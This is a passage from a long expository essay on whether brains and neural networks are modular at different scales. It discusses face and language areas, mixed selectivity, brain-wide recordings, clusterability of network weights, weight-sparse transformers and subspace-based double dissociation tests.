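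Both findings can be true of the same tissue. A face area with just two voxels might respond (10, 10) to faces, (3, 1) to shoes and (1, 3) to chairs. Its average response would be 10 to faces and 2 to either object, so the region would look specialized for faces and insensitive to the difference between shoes and chairs, even though the pattern across the two voxels distinguishes them perfectly.

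Neither result settles whether the rest of the brain uses that pattern. Evidence from disruption favors Kanwisher's side on this question. David Pitcher and colleagues (2009) applied magnetic pulses to three areas near the back of the brain, one that responds most to faces, one to bodies and one to objects. Disrupting each area impaired judgments about its own category and spared the other two. The fusiform face area lies too deep for the pulses to reach, so the experiment targeted a nearby face area instead. At the scale of regions, then, these areas pass a stronger test than a double dissociation, though patterns inside them may carry information about other things.

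More recently, *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reported that the area for bodies contains separate clusters for different body parts, and that the fusiform face area contains clusters tuned to features unrelated to faces. Many of the same features form maps that extend well beyond any single area. The face area looks like a module when its responses are averaged, but mapping it voxel by voxel shows several smaller clusters and parts of larger maps.

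### The language network

Language is the clearest human example of a system whose apparent modularity depends on scale. A set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people read or listen to sentences. Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher (2011) located these areas separately in each person, because their exact position varies, and found that they respond little or not at all to arithmetic, memory tasks or music. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found that damage to a different network, which is active during many kinds of demanding tasks, predicted lower scores on reasoning tests, while damage to the language network didn't. At the scale of whole networks, language looks like a module, and researchers have since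 run similar tests on language models.

Within the network, many theories assign syntax (how words combine) to a particular area and word meaning to others. Fedorenko and colleagues (2020) tested this with three kinds of experiment that earlier researchers had used to argue for such a split. In one, people read sentences that contained either a grammatical error or a word that made no sense. In another, they read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure, and the researchers measured how much the brain's response recovered when the words or structure changed. In the third, people judged whether the sentences in such pairs meant the same thing. No area responded more to syntax than to word meaning in any of the experiments, and some responded more to word meaning. The researchers also searched smaller sets of voxels within the areas and found none that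 specialized in syntax.

Critics reply that fMRI can't settle whether syntax and word meaning are separate systems. If every voxel contained one group of neurons for syntax and an equally large group for word meaning, every voxel would respond to both even though the systems were separate. An area can also respond to syntax without being necessary for it. William Matchin and colleagues (2020) studied people with aphasia and linked frontal lobe damage to leaving out small grammatical words, and damage toward the back of the temporal lobe to using grammar wrongly. This double dissociation within the language network is between two aspects of grammar, so it doesn't show that grammar is separate from word meaning.

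Fedorenko's side partly answers this well by pointing out that the proposals for a syntax area mostly came from fMRI, so fMRI is a fair way to test them. But fMRI's failure to find such an area is much weaker evidence about neurons. Finer recordings show differences that fMRI missed. Tamar Regev and colleagues (2024) used electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy and found three response profiles in the language network, which seem to reflect combining information over different numbers of words. These profiles partly intermingle in space and don't match the traditional split between syntax and meaning.

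### Neurons or populations?

Even if researchers could record every neuron, they would still disagree about whether neurons are the right unit. According to the neuron doctrine, which Horace Barlow applied to perception in 1972, researchers should explain what a brain does by finding out what its individual neurons respond to and how they connect. David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) argue that a population view explains cognition better. In this view, the explanation lies in the space of a population's possible activity patterns and in how activity moves through that space. R. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden (2021) go further and treat the population as the basic unit of computation. Their main tools are subspaces and directions, which they use much as AI researchers do.

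The neuron is also a reasonable choice of unit. Neurons have physical boundaries and connections that anatomists can trace, and some have clear functions. Certain cells in the visual system, for example, fire when something moves in a particular direction. A subspace has no connections of its own, so any activity in it has to come from neurons and synapses. And with enough neurons, a flexible analysis can find a direction in their combined activity that corresponds to almost anything.

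The main argument for using populations as the unit is that many neurons, especially in areas involved in decisions, respond to several things at once, which is called mixed selectivity. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) explain in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that *nonlinear* mixing lets a simple readout extract many different answers from the same population.

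To see why, suppose that an animal sees red or black circles and squares and has to press a lever for a red circle or a black square. One neuron fires for red and another for circles. A simple readout takes a weighted sum of their activities and presses the lever if the sum exceeds a threshold. No weights will work. The black square activates neither neuron, so its sum is zero and the threshold has to be negative. The red square and the black circle each activate one neuron, so both weights have to be below the threshold. The sum for the red circle adds these two negative weights, so it is even lower, and the animal fails to press the lever. The table shows how adding a third neuron, which fires only for red circles, solves the problem.

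| Picture | Color neuron | Shape neuron | Mixed neuron | −color − shape + 2 × mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Black circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Black square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of −0.5 now gives the right answer for all four pictures. There are three ways to sort the pictures into two pairs: by color, by shape, and by whether they belong to the lever's group. The specialized neurons support only the first two, and adding the mixed neuron makes the third possible.

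Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of two objects. Many neurons responded to combinations of the objects and the type of task. When the researchers removed the neurons' preferences for individual objects or task types from the data, they could still decode both from the activity of the population. The number of ways a simple readout could sort the task conditions also fell when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that these mixed responses help with the task. But this is only a correlation, and distraction might cause both the mistakes and the drop.

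Mixed selectivity doesn't rule out types of neuron. The title of the paper by Kaufman and colleagues implies that mixing can be categorical or category-free. In a categorical population, the neurons fall into a few groups, each with its own mixture, while in a category-free one, the mixtures vary without clear groups. Finding out which is true takes recordings of many neurons in many areas, which have only recently become available.

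### The same cortex at two scales

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 13,733 neurons in 43 regions of the cortex, taken from mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. They estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, such as the image's side, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of the whiskers. These estimates give each neuron a position in an eight-dimensional space, where any specialized types of neuron should appear as clusters.

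A clustering algorithm will return clusters even when none exist, much as a search for high Q finds modules in random networks. Posani and colleagues therefore generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real neurons. They ran the same algorithm on both sets and compared how well separated the resulting clusters were.

When the researchers examined each region separately, the real neurons formed better clusters than the artificial ones only in a few primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, the neurons looked like a single cloud with no distinct groups. But when they pooled neurons from the whole cortex, the researchers found clusters that reflected the brain's large-scale anatomy. In the abstract of a revised version, Posani and colleagues call the structure of the neural code "scale-dependent."

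These results are compatible. If one region's neurons form a cloud around −3 on some scale and another region's form a cloud around +3, neither region divides into clusters on its own, but the two together form two clusters. Posani compares this to maps of voters in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's press release for the version that *Nature* published in 2026. Some areas clearly lean one way, but each contains a mix of opinions. The researchers could often tell from a neuron's responses which part of the cortex it belonged to, even though most neurons were generalists.

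This pattern is the reverse of what Li and Subramani found in language models, where the large components looked unspecialized and the single neurons looked specialized. The comparison is loose, because Posani and colleagues measured responses and Li and Subramani measured the effects of damage, but it shows that finer units do not always look more specialized. The result depends on whether the borders of the large units follow the divisions between tasks. The borders of brain regions partly do, while every task a transformer performs passes through the same stack of blocks.

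It is less clear how far to trust the result within regions. Posani and colleagues' model explained, on average, 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and the mice did only one fairly simple task. Neurons that look like generalists in this task might fall into types in a more complex one. On the other hand, The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that the statistician Liam Paninski, who co-wrote the paper with Posani, thinks older studies overstated specialization. Researchers often recorded with a single electrode, which can miss quieter neurons that respond to many things.

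Other groups have found clusters where Posani and colleagues didn't. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes each neuron by 16 numbers, its responses to four kinds of trial at four points in time. In both the medial prefrontal and the posterior parietal cortex, the distribution of these responses differed significantly from a single bell-shaped cloud. In August 2026, Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* also reported evidence for clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks.

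Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers summarized the neurons. Posani and colleagues added up each neuron's sensitivity to a variable over time, so two neurons that respond to the same variable at different moments can get the same score. Keeping the moments separate could reveal types of neurons that are lost in the sum. Finding that neurons don't form a single cloud is also a weaker result than finding clearly separate groups.

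Dividing the cortex into areas can also hide what neurons in different areas have in common. *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders* compared neurons in five motor and touch-related areas of the mouse cortex. Average responses differed between areas, most of all between motor and touch areas, but each area contained nearly the full range of response types. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the areas are specialized, even though a single neuron's responses often would not show which area it came from.

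Borders between brain regions can also be drawn using neural activity. *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity* sorts neurons into eight categories by how they fire spontaneously. It finds more slow, regular firing in areas that rank high in the cortical hierarchy, which runs from sensory areas to those that integrate information. Nautilus' *The Brain Might Not Function Like We Thought It Did* presents this as a challenge to Brodmann's areas, an anatomical map that researchers still use as a standard reference. The finding suggests that anatomy isn't the only sensible way to draw regions. But a neuron's firing pattern at rest is indirect evidence of what it does, and nobody has shown that the new borders predict the effects of damage better than the old ones.

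### Signals almost everywhere

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey so far and covers most of the mouse brain. It combined recordings from 12 laboratories of 139 mice doing the wheel task that Posani and colleagues analyzed. The probes covered 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units. A unit here is a signal that the software assigns to one source, though it sometimes mixes several neurons. Only 75,708 units passed strict quality checks as clearly single neurons, so even the single neuron, the finest unit in this literature, depends on a sorting step.

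Activity related to upcoming movements appeared almost everywhere in the brain, as did responses to reward. Signals about the image appeared in fewer regions. MIT's McGovern Institute describes decision-making signals as surprisingly distributed and as evidence against the traditional hierarchical model of the brain.

Whether this counts against localization depends on the question. Movement looks global if we ask whether a region contains *any* signal about it, but the strength of that signal varies between regions. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) predicted the activity of more than 50,000 neurons from videos of mice and found that movement signals were stronger in areas closer to the muscles. Vision shows a similar gradient. In *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic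 sensory encoding*, features of the image were the best predictor for 39.6% of the units in the primary visual cortex, but for only 21.3% in one of the higher visual areas. Neither result fits the view that each function is confined to one area, or the view that every area does everything.

These surveys also record activity without disturbing it, so they can't show which regions a movement depends on. Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced regions with decision-related activity and seen little change in behavior. Either those regions weren't needed or other regions compensated, as can happen with attention heads.

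### Marr's levels are not sizes

People often bring up David Marr's three levels in this dispute. In *Vision* (1982), Marr, who studied how brains and computers see, argued that a full explanation of an information-processing system has to say what the system computes and why (the computational level), what representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and how the hardware carries them out (the implementational level). The levels are parts of an explanation of the same system, though people can easily mistake them for a scale from large to small.

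A cash register is one of Marr's examples. At the computational level, it adds prices, and addition is appropriate because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it might store numbers as decimal digits and carry from one column to the next. At the implementational level, it might use gears or transistors.

All three questions make sense for a whole brain, a region or a single neuron. Moving from regions to neurons makes the pieces of hardware smaller but keeps the explanation at the same level, so results that differ between units may reveal little about the algorithm. For example, a simple calculator can multiply by adding repeatedly. Addition and multiplication have different steps, but the calculator may use one circuit for both, and damaging that circuit would ruin both. Philosophers debate whether one grain of description is better than another,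 but Marr's levels don't settle this.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried these methods on a system that people already understand at every level. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early home computers and game consoles, down to its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

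Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were essential for only one game. By the usual logic of damage experiments, those could be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors," and together they would form double dissociations.

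That description misrepresents the chip. Its designers knew nothing about these games, and each transistor helps with some elementary operation, such as adding two bits. Jonas and Kording argue that a transistor's importance for one game is weak evidence of its real role and probably wouldn't generalize to other games. Selectivity was misleading too. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, although none of them has the function of representing brightness.

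No unit in this chip is smaller or more physically real than the transistor, and every measurement was exact. So better recordings at a smaller scale won't by themselves show how a system divides its work. Larger units that match the chip's design, such as the part that does arithmetic or the registers that hold numbers, would have given a more accurate picture, in which the games share nearly everything.

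The chip is an unusually poor test case for damage experiments. Its games differ in software but run on the same general-purpose hardware, whereas a brain's abilities depend partly on its wiring. Brains also have more redundancy, so losing one neuron rarely matters. But the choice of games would be a problem in any system. The 6502 has modules, including one for arithmetic, which a researcher could find by comparing tasks that need arithmetic with tasks that don't. The three games don't allow that comparison because they all need arithmetic.

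## Do the connections between neurons form clusters?

Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can look up the strength of every connection in it, whereas no one can yet list every connection in a human brain. Researchers can therefore keep the neuron as the unit and search the connections directly for clusters, which are the structural kind of module.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for clusters of neurons in networks that classify images. They treated each neuron as a node and linked neurons in neighboring layers, setting the strength of each link to the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. A weight of −2 therefore counts as much as a weight of 2. The method uses only the weights, not information about what any neuron responds to.

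They scored each division of the network into k groups by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (link strength leaving the group / link strength attached to the group's neurons)

Suppose a network has two groups, each with internal links of total strength 4, and the links between the groups have total strength 2. Each internal link counts twice because both of its ends are in the group, so each group's total connection strength is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Links to the other group make up 2 of that 10, or 0.2. The n-cut is the sum of this fraction over both groups, 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives 20%, the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it.

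Trying every possible division would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each neuron k coordinates, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The coordinates come from the first k eigenvectors of the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A holds the link strengths and D holds the sum of each neuron's link strengths. If the network consisted of k unconnected pieces, the neurons in each piece would get identical coordinates. Weak links between the pieces change the coordinates only slightly, so the groups are still easy to find.

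As a chance baseline, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network in the same way. They repeated this 50 times for most networks. They used 12 groups in all their main experiments.

### More clustered than chance

The table converts some of their n-cuts into the average share of connection strength that leaves a cluster. Lower numbers mean more clustering. Here, pruning sets most of the weakest weights to zero, and dropout silences random neurons during training.

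| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned, dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned, L1 penalty | 84% | 23% |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| VGG, small photos, pruned, dropout | 53% | 66% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Trained networks were usually more clustered than untrained ones, and often more clustered than their own shuffles. In the second row, the difference is about 23 times the standard deviation of the shuffled networks, but 70% of the connection strength still runs between clusters, so the clusters are far from separate. ResNet-50 had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only half a percentage point.

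There were exceptions. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, were no more clustered than their shuffles after pruning. Networks trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights, were far less clustered than their shuffles. The result also depended on the number of groups. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all of the pruned fully connected networks were more clustered than every one of their shuffles, but with 2 groups none were. So the result can change even when the unit stays the same, much as it did with the resolution limit.

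Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they showed networks two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to add them, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The addition task lets separate neurons handle each half of the image. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for addition and only 0.11 below it for naming. This supports their hypothesis, but the contrast was much weaker when they repeated the experiment with pictures of clothes (0.41 versus 0.35).

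Another of their experiments suggests that clusters can form without having separate jobs. They trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and all ten were more clustered than every shuffled version. Since training alone doesn't produce the clusters, learning evidently does. But random labels contain no natural subtasks, so it's hard to see what separate jobs these clusters could be doing.

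### Highly enmeshed

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reached a more negative conclusion. They clustered one weight matrix at a time and measured

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

A random division into k equal clusters should score about 1/k. In a small convolutional network trained on photos, the best score for two clusters was about 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 for two clusters but 0.24 for four, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. The clusters were described as highly enmeshed.

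These results are mostly compatible with the earlier ones. Filan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether networks are more clustered than chance, while Golechha and colleagues wanted clusters that people could study in isolation. If 70% of a network's connection strength runs between clusters, compared with 77% in shuffled versions of the network, then the network is more clustered than chance, but its clusters are clearly too interconnected to study in isolation.

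I put limited weight on the scores for Pythia, though, because the clustering algorithm doesn't maximize C directly. A score below chance means the algorithm found a worse division than the average random one, so it may have missed better clusters.

### Clusters that don't divide the work

Golechha and colleagues then tried to create modules by rewarding them during training. They divided the neurons of a layer into four equal blocks in advance and minimized

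loss = (ordinary prediction loss) − λC

where λ sets how much clustering is worth. Any weight between two blocks lowers C, so training pushes those weights toward zero. This works very well on the wiring. After two passes through the training data, Pythia's score for four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97.

The penalty also made circuits smaller. For each of the ten kinds of object in the photos, the researchers removed connections from the convolutional network until only those needed to recognize that object remained. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. The penalty could have directly removed at most 0.4% of the network's parameters, so training must have organized the remaining connections differently.

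But clustering the network didn't make its parts more specialized. The researchers switched off one cluster at a time, and then all clusters but one. In the clustered network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary network also specialized in particular objects. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary model had blocks that specialized in a type of question.

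Without the ordinary network as a control, the truck cluster would have been easy to mistake for a benefit of clustering. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may use the wrong granularity and that specialization could exist at another. The network could also divide its work by categories other than the ones the researchers chose to test.

By contrast, Casper, Hod and colleagues report in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* that image classifiers are often both highly clusterable and locally specialized. They looked for clusters that networks form on their own, whereas Golechha and colleagues imposed theirs, so both findings could be right. Béna and Goodman had already shown in toy networks that strong clusters can exist with little specialization.

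Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found a similar split in a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. Pruning 70% of its weights raised the gap between its n-cut and that of shuffled copies from 0.27 to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class of image, such as alligators. These class circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned ones. Relative to their size, the circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes after pruning as before.

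Pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights did not shrink. But the circuits did have about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, so pruning would have seemed to simplify them greatly if Zhang had counted weights instead of nodes.

Zhang tested whether these circuits capture anything real by restoring pruned weights. In a model pruned to 70% without further training, restoring the missing weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. Zhang's explanation for the unchanged circuits is that pruning removes weights from an already organized computation, while sparsity during training could change the organization itself.

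### Training with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took that other approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

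Limiting the number of nonzero weights makes neurons and the coordinates of the residual stream (its channels) much better candidates for the unit. In an ordinary transformer, rotating the stream doesn't change the output as long as the matrices rotate with it. But suppose a neuron takes input from a single channel with a weight of 1. If we rotate that channel and another by 45 degrees, the neuron needs weights of about 0.71 on both. Most rotations turn a sparse network into a dense one, so the limit favors one particular basis. It also discourages spreading a concept over many channels, because that takes more weights.

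The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string in a program with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every node outside it was held at its average value. The nodes were individual neurons and channels, and the edges were nonzero weights. When the circuits performed equally well, those in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that was as good at predicting code.

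The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit.

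Other circuits are less isolated. One that counts nested brackets uses 6 channels with 283 edges. Gao and colleagues also say that concepts are still spread over several nodes that have other functions too, especially in complex tasks, though less so than in dense models.

Even small circuits can overlap, but Sheng and Fu provide some evidence of separation in their sparse models of logical proofs. They found components that the model used for proofs combining several rules but not for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Ablating these components hurt the combined proofs and largely spared the single-rule ones. This is only half of a double dissociation, which would also require components whose ablation hurts the single-rule proofs and spares the combined ones. Combined proofs are also probably harder, so they may be more sensitive to any damage.

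Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to reach the abilities of the best dense ones.

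They therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, together with maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation mark channel in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. This suggests that a sparse model can help explain a dense one, but the evidence so far covers only a couple of simple tasks.

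### Does the model use these circuits?

A 2026 objection is that the search can assemble circuits that the full model doesn't use. It looks for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers when everything else is ablated, and the number of possible sets is huge.

In a small weight-sparse model trained on simple stories, a search of this kind found about 30 nodes that continued sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when." There is no reason to expect the full model to do this. The sensible task, choosing between "he" and "she," took about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task was harder to find, but not much harder. In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun even in sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the circuits almost always got these wrong.

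Part of the problem is normalization, which rescales a token's vector to a standard length before each block. Suppose a vector of length 10 includes a push of 1 toward the right answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces the push to 0.1. If ablation shortens the vector to length 2 but leaves the push intact, the push after rescaling is 0.5, five times stronger than in the full model. A few nodes can then produce an effect that originally took many. Zhang limited this amplification in the vision experiments and warns that, without the limit, circuits in pruned models can look smaller than those in dense ones.

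This objection is serious, but it doesn't apply equally to all of Gao and colleagues' findings. The search that produced the nonsense circuit set nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which tends to give larger and perhaps more faithful circuits. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect too. The bracket circuit also passed a test on the unpruned model. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made these mistakes.

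The objection also concerns the search, not training with sparse weights, so sparse models might still have much smaller circuits under a stricter search.

### Sparsity as a cause of specialization

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) varied sparsity while keeping the tasks and architecture the same. They trained small fully connected networks to take two binary numbers, a and b, and compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. To vary sparsity, they adjusted the strength of an L1 penalty that pushed weights toward zero.

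They used the single weight as their unit, which is finer than a neuron. They set each weight to zero in turn, measured the change in each answer, and selected the weights that mattered most for each task. They then scored how strongly the selected weights' importance was concentrated on single tasks. In the last of the three hidden layers, the median score rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer stayed much more general. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, produced less specialization in the later layers.

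Because only the penalty changed, this is good evidence that sparsity can cause specialization, at least in small networks with neatly defined tasks. The networks also had separate outputs for each task, which may have helped the later layers specialize.

When the researchers kept only one task's weights and silenced the rest, the network could still do much of that task but got worse at the others. This is weaker evidence than a damage test, since the other tasks may need some of the same weights. More impressively, the parts could be reused. Feeding the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights computed a(a + b) without further training, and with stronger penalties the result was at least as accurate as the full network's.

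In the digit networks of Filan and colleagues, by contrast, the L1 penalty left the wiring far less clustered than in shuffled copies. Those networks had only one task, so the results don't contradict each other. But a researcher who judged modularity only by clusters in the wiring might have rejected the L1 penalty, even though it made the weights specialize in the networks of Shi and colleagues.

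## Can a network without specialized neurons still be modular?

Sparsity encourages neurons to specialize by discouraging a network from spreading a task over many of them. Most networks train without that pressure, and in many of them nearly every neuron takes part in several tasks. Those tasks could still occupy separate subspaces that are diagonal to the neuron axes, as in the two-neuron layer that a rotation separated perfectly. Saha and colleagues looked for such subspaces in trained networks that nobody had designed to contain them.

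### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Take a layer with D neurons and call its activity h. Saha and colleagues multiply h by a D × D matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The aim is for z_A to hold the information needed for task A and z_B the information needed for task B. The residual, z_res, holds everything else.

Their three levels of modularity differ only in which Q they allow. Unit-level modularity allows permutations, which reorder the neurons without mixing them, so each block is a set of neurons. Orthogonal modularity allows any rotation of the axes. Linear modularity also allows Q to stretch and skew the space, as long as its condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest) stays below a limit. Each level allows every Q that the previous one does, since a permutation is a special case of a rotation, and a rotation is a linear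 map with a condition number of 1. The best possible separation therefore can't get worse from one level to the next.

Every level has D inputs and D outputs. Only the basis changes, so this comparison is cleaner than one between attention heads and neurons.

Gradient descent has to find Q. For networks with explicit tasks, the researchers minimize

loss = E_A(f_A(z_A)) + E_B(f_B(z_B)) + λR

Here f_A is a linear readout that predicts the answers for task A from z_A alone, and E_A measures its errors. The second term does the same for task B, and R keeps Q within the permitted family. The loss therefore favors blocks that are each sufficient for their own task, but it doesn't penalize information about task B in z_A or reward selective damage.

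The damage comes afterwards. While the network runs, the researchers apply Q at every time step, set one block to zero, convert the activity back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They summarize the effects in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

The intended losses, s₁ and s₂, are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing. The side effects, c₁ and c₂, are the drops when the other task's block is missing.

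The ten small networks that reported either the motion or the color of a stimulus are a good example. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Block set to zero | Motion task | Color task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing already gives 50% on this task, so reducing a network to guesswork lowers accuracy by only about 37 points, which makes 0.28 roughly three-quarters of the practical maximum. Scores from tasks with different chance levels therefore aren't directly comparable.

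Without the residual, performance on both tasks drops by about 15 points, so besides their separable parts for motion and color, these networks have something that supports both.

In these networks, neither reordering nor rotating the neurons separated motion from color. The index stayed near zero in both cases, whether each block had 2 dimensions or 50. Only maps that could stretch the space separated them, and 15 of the 256 dimensions per task were enough for most of the effect.

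### Eleven tasks in one network

The larger test revisits a result from Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained recurrent networks, in which the activity at each moment feeds into the next, on 20 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists give monkeys. How the neurons clustered depended mostly on the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each neuron. With softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which is never negative and has no upper limit, most networks formed more than five clusters of neurons, each active in its own subset of tasks. With tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a version of it without negative values, about 80% of networks had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering algorithm could return.

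Yang and colleagues suggested that methods that follow the activity of the whole population might suit such networks better. Saha and colleagues describe this as a conclusion that tanh networks lack modular structure, which is somewhat stronger than the original claim. Yang and colleagues had pointed out that linearly mixing the activity of a clustered network would hide the clusters from anyone examining single neurons.

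Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argued that tanh networks are modular even though most of their neurons aren't specialized. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks and measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each period of each task, such as the stimulus or the response. In tanh networks, most neurons varied in many of these periods. But the periods fell into groups similar to those in networks with other activation functions, so they concluded that tanh networks have clusters that are not aligned with single neurons.

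Their explanation is that tasks that could interfere with each other should use activity patterns at right angles, meaning that the patterns' products, neuron by neuron, add up to zero. Softplus activity can't be negative, so no product can be negative either, and the sum is zero only if the patterns share no active neurons. Softplus therefore pushes the network to use different neurons for these tasks. Tanh allows separation in any direction, so two patterns can use the same neurons and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are.

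The training data may also matter. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* presents a theory in which signals get their own neurons if the combinations of their values in the data are spread widely enough. Two networks with the same activation function could then differ in how specialized their neurons look just because they were trained on different data.

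Driscoll and colleagues relied on correlations for the tanh networks, and the damage experiments they show used a softplus network. Saha and colleagues ran the missing damage test on tanh networks. They trained 256-neuron networks on 11 of the tasks, with either softplus or tanh, and both kinds got more than 95% right on every task. This isn't an exact replication of the 2019 study. None of that study's plain tanh networks learned all 20 tasks, so its tanh results came from a design with extra gates that control what each neuron retains.

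The main comparison used two tasks with little in common. In one, called Anti, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, DM1, it sees two stimuli and has to respond toward the stronger one. A standard selectivity score compares how much a neuron's activity varies across trials of each task:

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A score beyond 0.5 in either direction means the neuron varies more than three times as much in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74% of softplus neurons were specialized, compared with 30% of tanh neurons. For the unit-level test, the researchers assigned each task the neurons with the most extreme scores. The table shows the resulting double dissociation indices.

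| Activation function | Unit | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

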